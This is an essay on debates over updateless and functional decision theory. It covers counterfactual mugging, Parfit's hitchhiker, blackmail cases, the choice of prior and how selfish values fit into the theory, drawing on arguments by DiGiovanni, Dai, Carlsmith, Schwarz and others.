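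To judge that you should do something is to claim that you have good enough reasons to do it. DiGiovanni argues that, if so, only those reasons can justify the judgment, and a strong feeling that it is right adds nothing to them. Such feelings are still useful for finding reasons. Most people feel that they should smoke in the smoking lesion case, because they think that choosing isn't about managing the news. Most also feel that they should cooperate with an exact copy, because the copy is certain to do the same, but that looks like managing the news too. We have to ask which of the two thoughts is sound on its own, rather than look for a theory that gives both verdicts.

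DiGiovanni applies this to functional decision theory, whose supporters often say that you are really an algorithm running in many places. That might be true, but if the main argument for it is that it explains why you should cooperate with your copy, that argument has the order of justification backwards.

DiGiovanni accepts that a strong intuition may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words, but thinks we have little evidence that our intuitions are reliable in this way. People rarely find out later that a persistent intuition about a thought experiment had a sound reason behind it, so they have had little chance to learn when to trust such intuitions.

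If this is right, it weakens most Dutch book arguments, because they object to a pattern of choices across several situations without identifying anything wrong with the preference behind any one choice. It also removes some, but not all, of the support that cases like "buy and copy" give UDT. DiGiovanni counts "it seems irrational to be dynamically inconsistent" as a possible reason, and a supporter of UDT can offer it. Christiano's complaint about the calculator also rests on more than a feeling about the verdict, because it identifies the step that counts the evidence twice.

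### Agents who would stop updating

Dai put a different objection to DiGiovanni in March 2024. Suppose you expect your future self to act against your present preferences, because it will have updated or will care only about itself. You don't want to commit to a particular plan, since your future self will have more time and computing power to find a good one. The natural solution is to change yourself into an agent that doesn't update and has no selfish values. Most agents in the universe will face this situation, so most agents at most times will be descended from ones that made the change. Almost no agents will then update, which is strange if updating is correct.

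DiGiovanni replied that an agent in this position should become updateless with respect to the beliefs it has at the time of the change, because it has no reason to discard what it already knows. Suppose Omega tosses a coin on Monday and you hear that it landed tails. On Tuesday you make yourself updateless, and on Wednesday Omega tosses a second coin, which also lands tails. If Omega now asks for $100 for each coin, on the usual terms, you pay for Wednesday's and refuse to pay for Monday's. A UDT agent with a prior from before both tosses pays for both.

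On the rarity of updating, DiGiovanni pointed out that the other agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to. An agent with no such predecessor is in a different position, so it isn't surprising that a different choice is best.

Dai then asked why the change should start from the present prior. If you aren't yet sure about UDT, you could resolve that if you are ever convinced, you will adopt it using today's prior rather than the one you have by then. Nothing seems to prevent you from carrying this out. But once convinced, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about UDT, and that it was only an accident that you hadn't. You might then ask why you shouldn't act as if you had made the resolution at fifteen.

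DiGiovanni answered that refusing to pay for Monday's coin would be a mistake only from the standpoint of some earlier self who was choosing between plans, which isn't your standpoint now. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have permanent control over their choices.

Dai's argument shows that updating tends to disappear among agents that can change themselves, but not that those agents were wrong to update before they changed. DiGiovanni's reply about the starting point seems sufficient for an agent that judges everything by EDT, but Dai doubts that people are such agents. We don't run a decision theory with a fixed utility function, and we judge our past choices by philosophical standards that we haven't yet worked out. Those standards could favour an earlier prior.

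### Which prior to return to

Carlsmith has some sympathy for following the policy you would have committed to, but he finds it very unclear which earlier viewpoint counts. In his version of the counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $1,000. If it is even, Omega gives you $1,000,000, provided you would have paid had it been odd. You are told that the digit is odd.

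If e is the prior probability that the digit is even, paying is better when e × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − e) × 1,000, or when e is above about 0.001. So you should pay unless your prior already includes enough arithmetic to settle whether the digit is even. But you may never have been in the position this calculation requires, where you know about Omega's offer but not the digit. Carlsmith asks how far back you are supposed to go for a prior. A prior from childhood might include a religion you have since abandoned. A prior from before birth would belong to nobody, and it isn't obvious whether it should include basic logic.

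Judging a policy from a still earlier viewpoint can also change the answer in unexpected ways. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an example named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in a desert and will die unless a passing driver takes him to the city. The driver is selfish and an excellent judge of people, and will take him only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him $10,000 on arrival. The best policy from the desert is to pay, but Carlsmith suggests that from an earlier viewpoint it might be to refuse such lifts altogether, to discourage one's younger self from going into the desert.

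The advice is even harder to follow because, as Finnveden points out, people don't have complete and coherent priors. He adds that the choice of prior may still matter after more evidence comes in. An agent may want to cooperate with distant agents whose choices match its own, and which of them it should help could depend on how common their values are under its prior.

In one reply, Jesse Clifton, who has written with DiGiovanni on these questions, suggested that a limited agent should act on its best estimate of what an ideal agent would choose. If the ideal agent is updateless, this means estimating what its prior would recommend. Clifton admits that it is unclear how to form such estimates, but notes that it is just as unclear when the ideal agent updates. Another proposal, called open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility or reconsiders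 how priors should be set, but not when it receives ordinary evidence. Finnveden finds this hard to assess without a clearer account of how an agent becomes aware of a possibility. The distinction between becoming aware of a possibility and receiving ordinary evidence matters because even two agents who each prove a different theorem can lose money by updating on their proofs.

### Accepting a certain loss

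The most common objection to UDT is that it sometimes requires an agent to accept an avoidable loss, even though the agent knows exactly what each option will bring. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You will never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and rarely approaches anyone who won't. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and your only options are to pay $1 or be ruined.

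Whether UDT advises refusing depends on the stakes and on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone he expects to pay and nobody else. If he is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying loses an expected 99 cents and a policy of refusing loses an expected $10,000, so a UDT agent pays. It refuses only if he is wrong less than about once in a million times. UDT therefore recommends the refusal that Schwarz finds insane only when an agent who would refuse will almost certainly never be blackmailed. That makes the advice less reckless as a policy, but the rare agent who is blackmailed anyway must still accept ruin to follow it.

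Carlsmith discusses the principle behind the objection, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what each option would bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. Parfit's hitchhiker violates it if he pays once he is in the city. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000, the ride costs $10,000, and the driver correctly predicts whether he will pay 99% of the time. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $990,000, or $980,100, and a policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Once he is in the city, though, paying only costs him $10,000, so according to both EDT and CDT he should keep the money.

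Carlsmith would be happy to pay. In the desert, he would gladly strap on a bomb that went off if he failed to pay, though he thinks it would be simpler to learn to keep commitments without one. He also suspects that the dispute is partly verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, and that one should commit to paying if one can. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the payment itself rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having.

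But some cases leave a real choice. Suppose aliens want to capture the Earth intact, and you have a button that would destroy it. They will stay away if they predict that you would press the button on seeing them invade. You would rather be enslaved than dead, but you would much rather be free. Say freedom is worth 100, slavery 10 and death 0, and the aliens' predictions are right 95% of the time. Then a policy of pressing has an expected value of 95, and a policy of not pressing has an expected value of 14.5. If the ships arrive anyway, a UDT agent still presses the button and kills everyone, because pressing is the better policy. Whatever one calls this, someone in that position has to decide whether to press, and Carlsmith points out that people in charge of nuclear weapons face decisions of the same kind.

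Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, denies that the hitchhiker gives up a guaranteed payoff. He argues that if the driver predicted correctly, "I am in the city and I don't pay" is impossible. He compares this to being offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that you will choose the bonk. You can't assess taking the cookie until someone explains what happens if you prove that statement false. In the hitchhiker's case, he dies in the desert. Carlsmith replied that an opponent might find this worse than violating the principle, because the hitchhiker is standing in the city and it seems plainly false that he would be somewhere else if he kept his money.

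A UDT agent doesn't need Soares's argument. It can grant that paying gains it nothing from here on, and say that it pays because it is carrying out the policy with the highest expected utility. This is more candid, but the dispute is then again about why someone already in the city should care how good the policy was as judged in the desert. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

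He questions whether agents who follow these policies do better overall. Among agents being blackmailed, those who pay do better than those who refuse, but agents known to refuse do better if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. And if someone punished agents for using functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that uses it.

Schwarz adds a case in which following the theory seems to make your life worse. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed the same theory, so if the theory implied that people shouldn't have children, you would probably not exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so according to the theory you should have the child. A UDT agent with these preferences has the child too, because its prior allows for the possibility that it doesn't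 exist. An EDT agent knows that it exists and stays childless. Defenders can answer that if the family had chosen otherwise, there would be no unhappy child to compare, but this will persuade only those who already think that a person who exists should weigh the possibility of never having existed.

Schwarz also thinks that giving an agent different values is a better way to get the benefits of refusing blackmail. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers will leave him alone. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own never does worse by keeping silent, and sometimes does better. This resembles Christiano's promise between A and B, with concern for others taking the place of a policy. It doesn't reproduce UDT's choices everywhere, since Schwarz's agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem,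 though Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

### Selfish values

If much of the dispute is about whom to care about, it matters whether UDT can represent people's ordinary concern for themselves. Its utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the world. A history can include the fact that Alice is happy, but it doesn't specify which person is "I", so it can't include the fact that I am happy.

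The difficulty appears if both of Christiano's buttons work, so that each copy can pay $1 to give the other $2. Once they have seen their letters, two selfish copies both refuse. UDT can't reproduce this result by giving A's dollars and B's dollars fixed positive weights a and b. If A presses, the weighted total changes by 2b − a, and if B presses, it changes by 2a − b. For neither to press, both amounts would have to be negative, but they add up to a + b, which is positive, so at least one copy presses.

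In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first cares about its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that maximises a reward it receives as input. The second is created with a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. The third starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

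The second design suits UDT, but human beings aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. The other two are unstable, because an agent of either kind would want to change itself before being copied. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. You don't know beforehand which copy you will be, so you prefer that the other copy get two units, which gives you an expected 1 unit instead of 0.5. But the copy that has to choose prefers the unit for itself.

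A commenter suggested that a brain can refer to itself without a detailed description. Similarly, a computer file can refer to a position on "this disk" without describing the disk. Self-reference of this kind explains how a person can be selfish, but it doesn't remove the instability. If someone copies the computer, the same reference refers to a different disk in each machine, just as "me" refers to a different person in A and in B.

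Dai sees no obvious way for a selfish person to become updateless. An artificial agent of the third kind would freeze its present values and keep favouring itself. A human might instead decide that it had been a mistake to let observations change those values, and rewind them. Someone who rewound them to before the first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know which is right, and thinks that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism. DiGiovanni doesn't see why the fact that few agents would keep such values should affect what anyone cares about.

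The question affects more than selfish agents. Armstrong showed that Beauty's betting odds depend on how she values her copies, so under UDT, disputes about self-locating probability become disputes about preferences. Dai later listed as open problems whether this is correct and where the preferences are supposed to come from. One reader of that list was more optimistic, and compared selfish copies to a person whose impatience makes her plans for next year conflict with what she will want then. On this view, a rational agent should be able to settle such conflicts by bargaining with itself. For A and B, the bargain would again be Christiano's promise, which they have to make before they see their letters.

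Full updatelessness seems to leave no room for selfishness, so Dai considered a compromise in which an agent cares less, but still somewhat, about worlds where it doesn't exist. Its utility function might have a part about other people, which never changes, and a part about itself, which changes as it learns. Such an agent could pay Omega when a charity's money was at stake and refuse when the money was its own.

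The compromise reduces the conflict between earlier and later choices but doesn't end it. Suppose that after seeing tails, an agent gives the heads world 0.9 times the weight of its own, and that the prize on heads is $105. Before the toss it favours paying, but afterwards it compares 0.9 × $105, or $94.50, with the $100 it would have to pay, and refuses. It would want to bind itself in advance to pay for any prize between $100 and about $111.
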